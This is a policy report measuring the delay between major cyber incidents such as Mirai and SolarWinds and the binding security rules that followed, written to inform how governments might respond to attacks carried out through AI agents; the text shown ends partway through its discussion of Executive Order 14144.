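# How long major cyber incidents take to produce binding security rules, and what that implies for AI agents

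## How the delay between an incident and a mandate is measured

Governments write many of their cybersecurity rules after an attack. The attack exposes a weakness, and officials decide whether to order organisations with the same weakness to fix it, by what legal route, and how soon. An order can take days or many years, and sometimes never comes. The usual delay now matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own through tools, accounts or networks to complete a task. If a serious attack is carried out through such agents, legislators and agencies will have to respond with much the same legal powers they used after earlier attacks, so past delays are a reasonable but imperfect guide to how long a response would take.

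The same incident can give two very different delays. On 8 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, announced that it had halted operations because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) notice *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) gives 27 May, 19 days later, as the date of the first order to operators of critical pipelines. Among other things, the order required them to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cybersecurity agency within DHS.

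In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring similar reports from critical infrastructure in general. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to Colonial and the earlier SolarWinds compromise. The duty to report begins only when CISA finishes a rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed a legal deadline in October 2025, and sent the text to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 10 November, five and a half years after the Colonial pipeline stopped.

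### Start and end points

The delay starts on the day an incident became public, because anyone can check the date of an announcement. Investigators revise their estimates of when an intrusion began, and governments seldom disclose when they first heard of one. Counting from the public date can make governments look slightly faster than they were, because attackers have usually been inside for some time by then, and officials may have known and begun drafting rules before the announcement.

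The delay can be measured to three different endpoints. The first binding order is the earliest binding instrument issued because of the incident, however few parties it covers. A binding instrument is a directive, rule, statute or contract condition that named parties must obey under threat of a legal or contractual penalty. The sector-wide mandate is a binding instrument that requires security measures of the whole class of organisations whose weakness the incident exposed. The compliance date is the first day a party can be penalised for not meeting a requirement.

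Suppose that in October attackers break into a billing program used by most American hospitals, and the vendor announces the theft the following March. Counting from the announcement instead of the break-in would make the measured delay before a mandate about five months shorter.

| Date | Event | End point | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, year 1 | The vendor announces the breach | (start date) | 0 |
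| 15 March, year 1 | CISA orders federal agencies to disconnect the program | First binding order | 14 days |
| 1 May, year 2 | The health regulator proposes security rules for all hospitals | None, since a proposal binds nobody | |
| 1 September, year 3 | The regulator publishes the final rule | Sector-wide mandate | 2 years 6 months |
| 1 March, year 5 | The regulator can first fine a hospital | Compliance date | 4 years |

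The government took two weeks, thirty months or four years to act, depending on which action ends the count. The order of 15 March came after two weeks, but it imposed no new duty on private hospitals, which had none until year 3, after thirty months, and faced no fine until year 5, after four years. An official defending the government's record would cite the two-week figure. Counting from the October break-in would add five months to each figure.

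The delay is harder to measure when one document sets several compliance dates. The pipeline directive took effect on 28 May 2021, but operators had seven more days to name a cybersecurity coordinator, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research centre that collects government documents.

### The channels and whom they can bind

A channel is the legal route by which a requirement is made. In the United States the quickest one reaches the fewest organisations.

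CISA issues emergency directives, which respond to a particular danger, and binding operational directives, which are standing orders. Under the federal information security statute, in govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, DHS may issue an emergency directive telling the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" on an information system when a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident puts the agency's security at substantial risk. The directive must use the least intrusive means possible and last for the shortest practicable period. The statute's definitions section, also on govinfo, describes a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency". DHS does not have to notify private companies before issuing a binding operational directive.

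Both kinds of directive apply only to federal civilian agencies. They cover systems that someone else runs on an agency's behalf, but not national-security systems or the most sensitive defence and intelligence ones. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," a CISA official told AFCEA, a military communications association. The directives do not bind private hospitals or banks. They can affect government contractors indirectly, through contract terms that follow some months later. The law firm Wiley noted in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that CISA's patching directive of June 2026 does not apply to contractors, but that CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate agency systems.

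Emergency directives are also temporary. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that CISA retired ten directives issued between 2019 and 2024 after finding that agencies had done the required work or that a standing directive now covered it. A short delay between an incident and the first binding order therefore does not show that the requirement will last.

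It is questionable whether CISA's directives are binding. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) describes a DHS inspector general's audit of a December 2024 directive that required secure settings for cloud software by June 2025. Of 102 civilian agencies, 88 failed to put all the mandatory settings in place, and 78 still had not done so in February 2026. The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to require full and timely compliance. SecurityWeek noted that a 2021 patching directive set deadlines but no penalties for agencies that missed them. The statute gives the director of the White House budget office the power to enforce accountability, but the audit suggests that this power has done little to change agencies' behaviour.

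These directives meet half of the definition of a binding instrument, because named parties must obey them but face almost no consequences if they don't. They still count as first binding orders, by exception, because the law makes them compulsory, but their deadlines do not count as compliance dates.

Some regulators have emergency powers over private companies. The best-developed are those of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens airport passengers, which used them to issue the pipeline order. If its administrator decides that a measure is needed immediately to protect transport security, TSA can issue it without public notice and comment and without the DHS secretary's prior approval. The measure lapses after 90 days unless a board drawn mostly from Cabinet departments ratifies it, in which case it can run for up to a year.

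In *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration* (FindLaw), two freight railways challenged TSA's use of this power after it had issued five successive cyber directives for rail, starting in October 2022. They argued that an emergency is a sudden, unforeseen event, so a constant threat of hacking cannot be one. The federal appeals court said this argument had "intuitive appeal" but rejected it, citing the breadth of the statute and national emergencies that presidents have kept in force for decades. It also held that TSA need not weigh costs against benefits before issuing a directive, although TSA estimated that a permanent version would cost freight railways about $100 million a year. A regulator can keep a whole sector under orders for years by renewing them, but only if its statute has such an emergency clause.

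A president's executive order mainly instructs federal agencies. It reaches companies through the conditions the government writes into its contracts, so a firm that sells nothing to the government can generally ignore them. A contractor that breaks them faces contractual penalties, up to losing the government's business. These conditions can be slow to arrive, since government-wide ones normally need their own rulemaking. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, described one set as only nearing completion in October 2026. Those rules will require contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to report breaches within 72 hours and meet standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

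US agencies ordinarily bind a whole industry through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. The process is slow partly by design, so that the affected companies can object before they have to pay to comply. Mascellino noted that many comments on CISA's reporting rule asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a better fit with other federal reporting rules, and SC Media adds that a DHS shutdown disrupted the schedule. The rail directives are in a similar position. TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, closed comments in February 2025 and had taken no further step by the time the appeals court ruled.

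A statute can bind almost anyone, but legislatures often leave the details to an agency, and the date of enactment is then a poor measure of when the duties begin. Congress passed the 2022 reporting law within about a year of the Colonial attack, but companies still do not have to file reports under it.

Enforcement actions and private contracts can also impose binding security requirements. In an enforcement action, a regulator applies an existing law to the company that had the incident. A settlement may require that company to adopt a security programme and undergo outside audits, but it does not bind competitors, which may have the same weakness. Private contracts can cover an entire trade across borders without legislation. The payment-card networks, for example, back a common security standard, and banks that process card payments impose it on merchants through their contracts, with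 fees or loss of card processing for those that fall short. The standard covers only the data that the card networks want protected.

### What the orders require

The speed of an order also depends on its content. Orders issued after incidents have four kinds of content, which require very different things of the recipient.

A patch order requires organisations to repair or disconnect particular products by a deadline. CISA's directive of June 2026 is a general version that ranks flaws by how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain (CISA, 2026). Patch orders are quick to write because the fix usually exists already.

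Reporting duties oblige an organisation to tell the government about incidents. The first pipeline directive falls mostly in this category because it chiefly produced information for the government, although it also required operators to compare their defences with TSA's existing guidelines and draw up a plan for closing the gaps.

Rules that mandate security controls require companies to change their defences, for example by adding multifactor authentication or dividing a network so that an intruder cannot move across it. These rules cost the most, and companies oppose them most strongly. On 20 July 2021, 73 days after the start date, DHS announced a second directive that required pipeline operators to adopt specific protections.

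Higher penalties punish breaches of an existing duty more heavily. Parliaments can pass them quickly because they don't have to work out any technical requirements. Australia raised its penalties after two large data thefts in 2022.

A reporting duty or a higher penalty can be a first binding order, but neither is a sector-wide mandate on its own, because neither requires anyone to adopt security measures. We read "mandate" this strictly because the question for AI agents is largely when someone would have to put particular safeguards in place, and a company facing a larger fine has to work out for itself what to change. Someone who thinks large fines are the best way to improve security would object, with some justification, that this reading undercounts what governments have done.

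### Rules already in progress and mandates still awaited

Some rules issued after an incident were already in progress before it. Suppose an agency proposes security standards for water companies, hackers disable a water plant two years later, and the agency issues the final rule three months after that. The delay measured from the incident is three months, but the rule took 27 months from its proposal, and the attack can at most have sped up the last three. Any mention of such a delay should note that the rule was already in progress, because otherwise governments would look much faster than they are when they start from nothing.

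Some mandates have not arrived by the time counting stops. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the true delay is unknown but is at least as long as the time elapsed so far. For example, the delay for CISA's reporting rule was at least five and a half years as of 10 November 2026. Leaving censored cases out would make the typical delay look too short, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing. Treating them as if the mandate had arrived on the last day counted would also make it look too short, so any calculation across cases has to use their delays as minimums.

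### How the cases were chosen

The record consists of eight cases:

- the Mirai botnet of 2016, a network of hijacked home devices;
- SolarWinds, a compromise of widely used software that became public in December 2020;
- Colonial Pipeline, in May 2021;
- Log4j, a flaw in a common piece of logging software, in December 2021;
- the data thefts at Optus and Medibank, an Australian telephone company and a health insurer, in 2022, taken together;
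- MOVEit, a mass theft through a file-transfer product, in 2023;
- Change Healthcare, a ransomware attack on a US medical payments processor, in 2024;
- Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecommunications networks, in 2024.

Each incident caused widespread harm and has a reasonably clear public date. Together they cover several sectors and more than one country, and at least one, MOVEit, produced no new mandate.

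These choices bias the result, mostly towards shorter delays. Governments act mainly on incidents that do wide harm, so the typical breach, which few people hear about, probably leads to no binding rule far more often than this list suggests. This matters less for AI agents, because the question there also concerns a serious compromise. Requiring a clear public date favours sudden events over intrusions that come to light piece by piece, and sudden events are easier to legislate about. Choosing well-known attacks also skews the list, since an attack may be well known partly because a law followed it.

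MOVEit is on the list because of its outcome, so one in eight is not an estimate of how often governments do nothing. Most of the instruments are American, and a parliamentary government with a majority can pass a bill faster than Congress usually does. The later incidents have also had less time to lead to a mandate, since by December 2026 Mirai is ten years old and Salt Typhoon about two.

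## The Mirai botnet of 2016 and the laws on connected devices

Mirai, the oldest of the eight cases, was a malicious program that spread through household devices connected to the internet, mainly cameras, routers and digital video recorders. Manufacturers had shipped many of these with the same username and password on every unit, and many owners never changed them. Each infected device searched the internet for others that accepted remote logins and tried a table of more than 60 common factory settings, according to Business Law Today, a legal magazine. When a login worked, the program installed itself on the new device, which then began searching too. Owners usually noticed nothing because their devices kept working.

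*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traces the botnet's spread over seven months and reports a peak of 600,000 infected devices. Other counts range from the British government's 300,000 to the 2.5 million that the security company McAfee gave in April 2017, which is probably a running total.

Mirai's operators used these devices for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. One such attack kept a cybersecurity blog offline for nearly 77 hours. On 21 October 2016 attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a company that ran part of the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a site's name into the numerical address a browser needs. Browsers could not look up the addresses of Dyn's customers, so Twitter, Netflix and other sites were out of reach for about six hours, although their own servers were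 working.

The delays below run from that day. Mirai had already disrupted large services in September, but counting from then would add only about a month to delays that lasted years.

### Why no agency could act at once

No agency supervised webcam makers in the way that TSA supervises pipelines. Crowell & Moring's *California Enacts First IoT Security Law in U.S* describes an American industry that largely regulated itself, apart from occasional cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. (IoT stands for "internet of things", meaning everyday objects with an internet connection.) The FTC can pursue one company at a time, after the event, for unfair or deceptive practices. Even that power looked uncertain by 2018, when a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a laboratory company, LabMD, to keep "reasonable" data security, because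 the wording was too indefinite. DHS could have ordered federal agencies to secure their own cameras, but the order would not have covered anyone else's.

The harm also fell on third parties such as Dyn, which had no contract with the manufacturers and no dealings with the owners of the cameras attacking it. The owners lost little beyond some electricity and bandwidth, so they had no reason to pay more for a safer camera, and manufacturers had no reason to build one. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Support for SB-327 Information Privacy* (2017), a letter from a digital-rights group to California legislators, called this a potential market failure. It cited the technologist Bruce Schneier's description of companies that build devices offshore, rebrand them and sell them cheaply to unsuspecting buyers. Data-breach laws were little help because the attackers wanted the devices' bandwidth,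 not anyone's personal records.

The White House responded within seven months with Executive Order 13800 of May 2017, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described in a 2026 publication as the government's response to botnets such as Mirai. The order's section on botnets asked two departments to look for ways to reduce them and report back. It required nothing of device makers or owners, so it does not count as a first binding order.

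Four jurisdictions acted to create binding rules, which required new law or, in Europe, a power that nobody had yet used for this purpose.

| Instrument | Adopted | Delay | Duties began | Delay | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 327 | 28 September 2018 | 1 year 11 months | 1 January 2020 | 3 years 2 months | Makers of devices sold in California |
| US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act | 4 December 2020 | 4 years 1 month | 4 December 2022 (purchase ban) | 6 years 1 month | Federal agencies |
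| EU radio-equipment requirements | 29 October 2021 | 5 years | 1 August 2025 | 8 years 9 months | Firms selling connected radio devices in the EU |
| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | 6 December 2022 | 6 years 1 month | 29 April 2024 | 7 years 6 months | Manufacturers, importers and distributors |

### California's law

Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 327 together with an identical bill, AB 1906, and neither could take effect without the other. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires manufacturers to give each connected device a "reasonable security feature or features". These must suit the device's function and the information it handles, and must protect the device and its information from unauthorised access or tampering. A connected device is any object that can connect to the internet and has an IP or Bluetooth address.

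The law's only specific measure concerns passwords. If a device allows logins from outside the local network, the law treats the login as a reasonable security feature when each unit has its own preset password, or when the device makes the user create new credentials before first use. Mirai's table of factory logins would have been little use against devices built either way.

It is unclear how much the law requires beyond a good password. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, complained that the password clause lets a manufacturer do nothing more, although passwords are only one part of security. AB 1906's author replied that the drafters had worded the clause to avoid that result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2392* (2022), an analysis of a later bill, found the wording "arguably unclear". On one reading, a device must already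 satisfy the general duty, and also have a good password, before the clause treats it as satisfying that duty, so the clause would have very little effect.

A gap in the definition of "manufacturer" may matter more. The term covers a company that makes a device or contracts with someone else to make it, but excludes one that only buys a finished device and puts its brand on it. The Center for Democracy & Technology had described this practice to the legislature a year earlier. The duty then falls on the offshore factory, which a Californian district attorney will find it hard to take action against, and not on the company that sells the device under its own name.

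SB 327 is the first binding order in this case. It also counts as the sector-wide mandate, because it requires security measures of every manufacturer that sells in California, wherever the factory is. If the mandate had to be a nationwide American law, Mirai would be a censored case, since the federal Act of 2020 does not cover devices sold to the public.

### The federal Act

Congress began work on a law early but was late to finish it. Senators introduced a bill on 1 August 2017, nine months after the Dyn attack. According to Fortune (2017), the bill would have required vendors selling connected equipment to the government to make it patchable, and barred them from supplying devices with unchangeable passwords or known vulnerabilities. A Senate aide who helped write the bill told Fortune that the drafters wanted "the lightest touch".

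The version that passed more than three years later was less demanding. The U.S. Congress' *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* (2020) places its duties on the government. NIST had 90 days to write standards for how agencies use and manage connected devices, and the White House budget office then had 180 days to make agency policies consistent with them. From December 2022, an agency may not buy or use a device if its chief information officer finds that the device would prevent the agency from meeting those standards. The agency's head can waive the ban if that officer determines that national security or research requires the device, or that the agency has secured it by another effective method.

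A vendor that ignores the Act loses some federal sales at worst. An agency that ignores it may be mentioned in a report that congressional auditors must write every two years for six years. The Act's deadline does not count as a compliance date because it carries no penalty, the same rule applied to CISA's directives.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government began with a voluntary code of practice, published in 2018. According to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill*, the government preferred industry self-regulation until it grew concerned that too few companies were following the code. After consultations, the Act became law in December 2022. Regulations made in 2023 set the requirements, and the full regime took effect on 29 April 2024 (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

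The Office for Product Safety and Standards, in *Regulations*, lists three requirements: a ban on universal default and easily guessable passwords, a duty to publish how people can report security problems, and a duty to publish the minimum period for which the product will receive security updates. Britain has no general standard of reasonable security, so it requires less than California appears to, but a manufacturer can tell whether it has complied. Importers and distributors also have duties, which partly addresses the offshore gap in the Californian law. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of global revenue, as Baker McKenzie's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2024) notes, and ministers can order a company to stop selling.

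A 2014 EU directive on radio equipment already allowed the European Commission to apply extra requirements to chosen classes of product, and in October 2021 the Commission applied three of them to wireless devices that connect to the internet. These devices must not harm the network or misuse its resources in a way that degrades service, must protect any personal data they handle, and must guard against fraud if they can transfer money. The Commission set a start date of August 2024, then delayed it by a year because the technical standards were not ready. The EU Cyber Resilience Act, a broader product law, will later take over these requirements.

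### Enforcement so far

No fine or court case under any of these laws appears to have become widely known by December 2026, although California's had been in force for nearly seven years. Only the attorney general and city, county and district prosecutors can enforce SB 327. It bars private lawsuits and, as Advertising Law Updates' *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law* pointed out, names no specific penalty. Prosecutors could presumably rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice, but they have many other priorities. The Assembly committee's 2022 analysis examined SB 327's wording at length but cited no case under it.

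Britain has a regulator with staff and powers, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, but it is not a specialist and also recalls products such as defective life jackets. It can settle matters through compliance notices and negotiated undertakings, so an absence of headline fines does not prove inactivity. Manufacturers may also have dropped shared passwords because the laws required it, which would leave little to prosecute. The enforcement record therefore cannot show whether companies are obeying the law or nobody is checking.

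### How far Mirai caused these laws

None of the bills was in progress before the attack, so earlier work on them does not distort these delays. However, Mirai was one of several causes, and how much it contributed differs from law to law.

SB 327 began as a privacy bill. Its author, Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, presented it in 2017 as a way to stop toys from spying on children. Public News Service (2017) reported that it was nicknamed the Teddy Bears and Toasters Act. The Senate's floor analysis, quoted in Reed Smith's *California Legislature Seeks to Regulate IoT Data Security* (2018), warned that strangers might "conduct surreptitious surveillance on homes". Legislators also referred to hacked dolls and cars. In its 2017 letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology did cite Mirai, along with ransomware that locked hotel guests out of their rooms and a vibrator maker that had collected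 its customers' data.

The bill stalled in June 2017 and came back in January 2018. By the time it passed, it had lost the earlier draft's disclosure and consent duties, as Kelley Drye's *California Passes Bill Requiring Reasonable Security Features for Connected Devices* noted. It had also gained the password clause, which the Center's summary of the 2017 text does not mention. The clause appears to have been a response to attacks through default passwords. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the twin bill, told Techwire that recent attacks of this kind had made unique logins a necessity (*Bill Would Beef Up Security in Smart Devices*). When the governor signed, Irwin's office gave Mirai as its first example in *Assemblymember Irwin Bill to prevent hacking of IoT devices signed into law* (2018).

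California would quite likely have passed some law on connected devices without Mirai, since the toy scandals were enough to start one, but that law might well have covered recording and consent. Mirai probably explains the shift to security. The 23-month delay is best read as the time the state took to respond to a series of scandals, of which Mirai was the largest.

Mirai's link to the federal law is more direct. The security journalist Brian Krebs, whose site had been one of Mirai's targets, reported that senators developed the 2017 bill in direct response to the previous year's attacks (Krebs on Security, 2017). That would explain why the bill appeared within nine months, but not why Congress took another forty months to pass it.

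British officials cited Mirai repeatedly, including in the government's factsheet on the bill and in *Policy background*, part of the Act's explanatory notes, alongside compromised security cameras in Singapore and a casino that lost customer data through a thermometer in a fish tank. The government already knew about Mirai when it chose a voluntary code in 2018, so the industry's poor uptake of that code better explains the Act's timing. The case that Mirai led to binding rules is weakest in the EU. The duty not to degrade networks fits Mirai closely, but it was in the directive two years before the attack, and the duties on privacy and fraud address other problems.

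### Why a state moved first

California needed no supervising agency because it regulated the sale of connected devices. A state can set conditions on goods sold there, so foreign manufacturers must meet them or give up the Californian market. Few companies want to build a separate version for one state, which is why Crowell & Moring expected the law to become a de facto standard.

The legislature also saved time by not defining the duty in detail. Writing technical rules for everything from thermostats to baby monitors would have taken expertise it lacked, and Irwin's office argued that prescriptive rules would soon go out of date. Opponents had fair objections. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents video-game companies, said existing law already required reasonable protections. Home-appliance makers wanted national standards and warned that each locality in California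 could enforce an undefined duty in its own way.

This combination of a new product, no supervisor and a willing state legislature matters for AI agents because American states have also moved ahead of Congress in regulating AI. California's example suggests that a state can bind a whole industry in about two years, with a duty that is broad, hard to interpret and rarely if ever enforced.

In 2022 the legislature let manufacturers comply with SB 327 through a security label that follows NIST's criteria, although no such labelling scheme existed in the United States when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill. In June 2026 the same committee considered a bill to make manufacturers disclose how long they will support a device, which SB 327 does not require. The committee's analysis, *SB 898* (2026), cited the British Act as a precedent.

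## SolarWinds, December 2020, and the rules for software sold to the US government

When Mirai struck, US officials had no authority over the companies whose devices spread it. In the SolarWinds compromise, the government was both a victim and a customer, so it could give orders to its own agencies and use its purchasing to pressure software companies. It issued the orders within hours, but it took three and a half years to apply the pressure and withdrew it about nineteen months later.

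### The compromise

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. Attackers gained secret, long-lasting access to the company's build process, which turns source code into a finished product, and inserted their own code. SolarWinds then sent the result to its customers as an ordinary update. Customers who followed the usual advice to install updates promptly gave the attackers a way into their networks.

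SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an affected version of Orion. On most of their networks, the malicious code only contacted a server to announce its presence. The attackers chose a much smaller number of networks to break into further, and in February 2021 the White House put the victims at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Orion was useful for spying because it stored the credentials for much of the equipment it monitored. CISA's emergency directive on the compromise, *ED 21-01*, therefore required agencies to treat every machine monitored by an affected copy as compromised too. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

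The start date is 13 December 2020, when Reuters reported that hackers had taken information from the Treasury and a Commerce Department agency. The security company FireEye had disclosed its own breach the week before, but it became clear only later that the same attackers were responsible. Counting from FireEye's announcement would add five days to every delay below.

### The same-day directive

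SC Media's *Disconnect or power down* reported that CISA issued its directive that evening, so the first binding order came the same day. It was only CISA's fifth emergency directive. Federal civilian agencies had to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion immediately. Agencies with skilled staff first had to copy the memory of the affected machines to preserve evidence of the attack. By noon the next day, each department's chief information officer had to confirm to CISA that the machines were off the network.

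CISA could act this fast because the order was simple: there was no patch to test, and disconnection was the only known remedy. More complicated instructions followed in supplements. The third, on 6 January 2021, let agencies use Orion again if they met extra security conditions and installed a version that the National Security Agency had examined. Agencies whose networks the attackers had explored further had to keep the affected machines disconnected until they had consulted CISA. CISA also warned that the attackers had probably learned enough about Orion's code to find other flaws in it, which removing the malicious code would not fix.

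Emergency directives apply only to civilian agencies, so a bank or hospital running the same version of Orion received advice but no order. The directive also imposed no duty on SolarWinds or its competitors, although the attackers had exploited a weakness in SolarWinds' build process.

CISA retired the directive with nine others in January 2026, on day 1,852. According to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*, CISA had concluded that changes in agencies' practices had made this one obsolete.

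### From an executive order to a form

Getting at the cause took a longer chain of instruments, most of which applied to other parts of the government.

| Instrument | Date | Days from 13 December 2020 | Who had to act | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Directive 21-01 | 13 December 2020 | 0 | Federal civilian agencies | Disconnect Orion |
| Executive Order 14028 | 12 May 2021 | 150 | Federal agencies, chiefly NIST and the White House budget office | Write security standards for software the government buys, and make agencies apply them |
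| NIST Secure Software Development Framework, version 1.1 | February 2022 | About 420 | Nobody | Nothing, since it is guidance |
| Memorandum M-22-18 | 14 September 2022 | 640 | Federal agencies | Use only software whose producer vouches for how it was made |
| Memorandum M-23-16 | 9 June 2023 | 908 | Federal agencies | The same, with later deadlines and more exemptions |
| Attestation form | 11 March 2024 | 1,184 | Companies that want federal agencies to use their software | Sign a statement about their security practices |
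| Executive Order 14144 | 16 January 2025 | 1,495 | Procurement officials and CISA | Write the statements into contracts and check them |
| Executive Order 14306 | 6 June 2025 | 1,636 | Nobody, on this point | Cancelled the contract and checking plan |
| Memorandum M-26-05 | 23 January 2026 | 1,867 | Federal agencies | Set their own policies, with the form now optional |

The software section of Executive Order 14028 is clearly about SolarWinds, although President Biden signed the order four days after Colonial Pipeline announced its shutdown. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), lists separate build environments, audits of access and multifactor authentication among the practices that software producers should follow. These practices would do little against ransomware at a pipeline company. The order also set up a Cyber Safety Review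 Board and assigned it the events of December 2020 as its first case.

SolarWinds was not the only cause of the executive order. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain*, a law firm's analysis, described the order as a response to SolarWinds and similar incidents, and to years of concern about suppliers that had already led to several restrictions on federal purchasing. NIST had published the first version of its software framework in April 2020, eight months before the attack became public. That version was voluntary, so it does not count as a rule already in progress, but it gave NIST a text to revise.

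The order gave NIST 180 days to publish preliminary guidelines and another 90 to issue guidance, and NIST met both deadlines. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, then had 30 days to take steps to make agencies follow the guidance when they bought software. Separately, DHS had a year to recommend contract language to the council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common rulebook for contracts. The council would amend the regulation "as appropriate", and agencies would then remove software that didn't meet the new terms from their existing contracts. The order gave the council no deadline for amending the regulation, and the council never did.

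A deadline might not have helped much. The same order gave the council until about the end of September 2021 to publish a proposed contract clause on reporting cyber incidents, but the council didn't publish it until October 2023.

### What the agencies and the vendors had to do

The framework covers how a company prepares its staff and systems, protects its code, produces secure releases and deals with vulnerabilities found later. OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), or M-22-18, prohibited agencies from using new software, or major new versions of old software, unless the producer had attested that it followed practices drawn from NIST's guidance. Agencies had 270 days to collect these attestations for critical software and a year for everything else.

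Agencies could not easily collect security attestations from software vendors without a standard form. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to get OMB's approval before they put the same questions to ten or more people or companies, and CISA's form went through that process, including public comment. On 9 June 2023, two days before the first deadline, OMB issued its *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023), which replaced the fixed dates with deadlines of three months after the form's approval for critical software and six months for the rest. The final form appeared on 11 March 2024, eighteen months after the original memorandum. CISA estimated that a company would need three hours and twenty minutes to complete it.

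The form, in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), covers four sets of practices:

- building software in secure environments, which includes separating those environments from one another, logging and auditing access to them, using multifactor authentication and monitoring for intruders;
- making a good-faith effort to keep the sources of its code trustworthy, including code from other companies;
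- keeping records, as far as feasible, of where each component came from;
- checking for vulnerabilities before each release and running a programme through which outsiders can report them.

The first set responds most directly to SolarWinds, since the attackers had worked from inside the build environment. It would have made their job harder but probably would not have stopped them. In Executive Order 14144, signed in January 2025, President Biden conceded that secure development practices are not enough against a determined state with ample resources.

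The company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. Alternatively, an approved outside assessor could confirm that the company met the requirements. A company that later stopped following the practices had to tell every agency it had sent the form to.

### How a purchase condition reaches a private company

Suppose a company sells accounting software to a federal department and is about to release a major new version. Congress has passed no law on how the company must protect its build systems. OMB cannot give the company orders, but it can tell the department to stop using the software unless the company signs a form. The company then has to choose between signing and losing the department's business.

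If the company cannot truthfully sign, it can list the practices it does not follow, explain how it limits the resulting risk and submit a plan for adopting them. The department may keep using the software if it finds this information satisfactory and asks OMB for an extension. Otherwise, the 2023 memorandum required the department to stop using the software.

If the company signs falsely, older laws apply. A wilfully false statement to the government can be a crime, as the form warned. The False Claims Act also allows the government to recover up to three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Insiders can sue under the Act on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so an engineer who knew that the build servers had no multifactor authentication would have had a financial reason to report it. Crowell & Moring's *CISA Releases Draft Secure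 Software Development Self-Attestation Form* advised vendors to be confident of their compliance before signing, because the Justice Department was already using the Act against companies that had misrepresented their cybersecurity.

Procurement rules can therefore apply to private firms without a new statute, and they may protect people who are not federal employees. Most software companies build one version of a product for all their customers, so a company that secures its build environment to keep a federal contract also makes the copies it sells to hospitals and banks safer.

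The attestation requirement has gaps. The 2023 memorandum exempted open-source software that agencies download directly. It also exempted proprietary software that anyone can obtain free of charge, such as web browsers, because an agency that pays nothing has no opportunity to negotiate. Component producers did not have to sign, since the company selling the finished product was responsible for everything in it. Signatories attested only "to the best of my knowledge", which makes a knowing falsehood harder to prove, and nobody routinely checked their answers.

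The legal basis was also weaker than it looked, because the memoranda bound agencies, while a vendor was bound only by what it chose to sign. A clause in the acquisition regulation would have made the promise a standard term of federal contracts. In March 2024, Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Approves Final CISA Secure Software Attestation Common Form* (2024) described the drafting of such a rule as nearly complete, but the rule had not appeared. The law firm Wiley told its clients in *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?* that the final form had started the compliance period even without the rule. Agencies filled in the details individually. The Commerce Department's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024), for instance, gave the department's buyers instructions on 31 May 2024, days before they had to start collecting forms for critical software.

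The compliance date for producers of critical software was June 2024, about three and a half years after the start date, because that was when they could first lose federal business for failing to attest. For other vendors, it was September.

By the strict reading used for Mirai, SolarWinds has not led to a sector-wide mandate in the United States. The weakness was in how software companies protect their build systems, but the requirement applied only to software the government used, just as the federal Act of 2020 applied only to devices that agencies bought. SolarWinds is therefore a censored case, with a delay of almost six years so far. A looser reading is defensible because most large software companies sell to the US government. It would put the mandate at day 640, with the compliance date still in June 2024.

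### The reversal

President Biden's Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), noted that some vendors had promised to follow security practices and then failed to fix well-known flaws. It called for contract terms requiring vendors to send CISA their attestations, supporting evidence and a list of their federal civilian customers. CISA would check a sample of the attestations, and the National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results by company and product. The order encouraged the Director to refer failures to the Attorney General.

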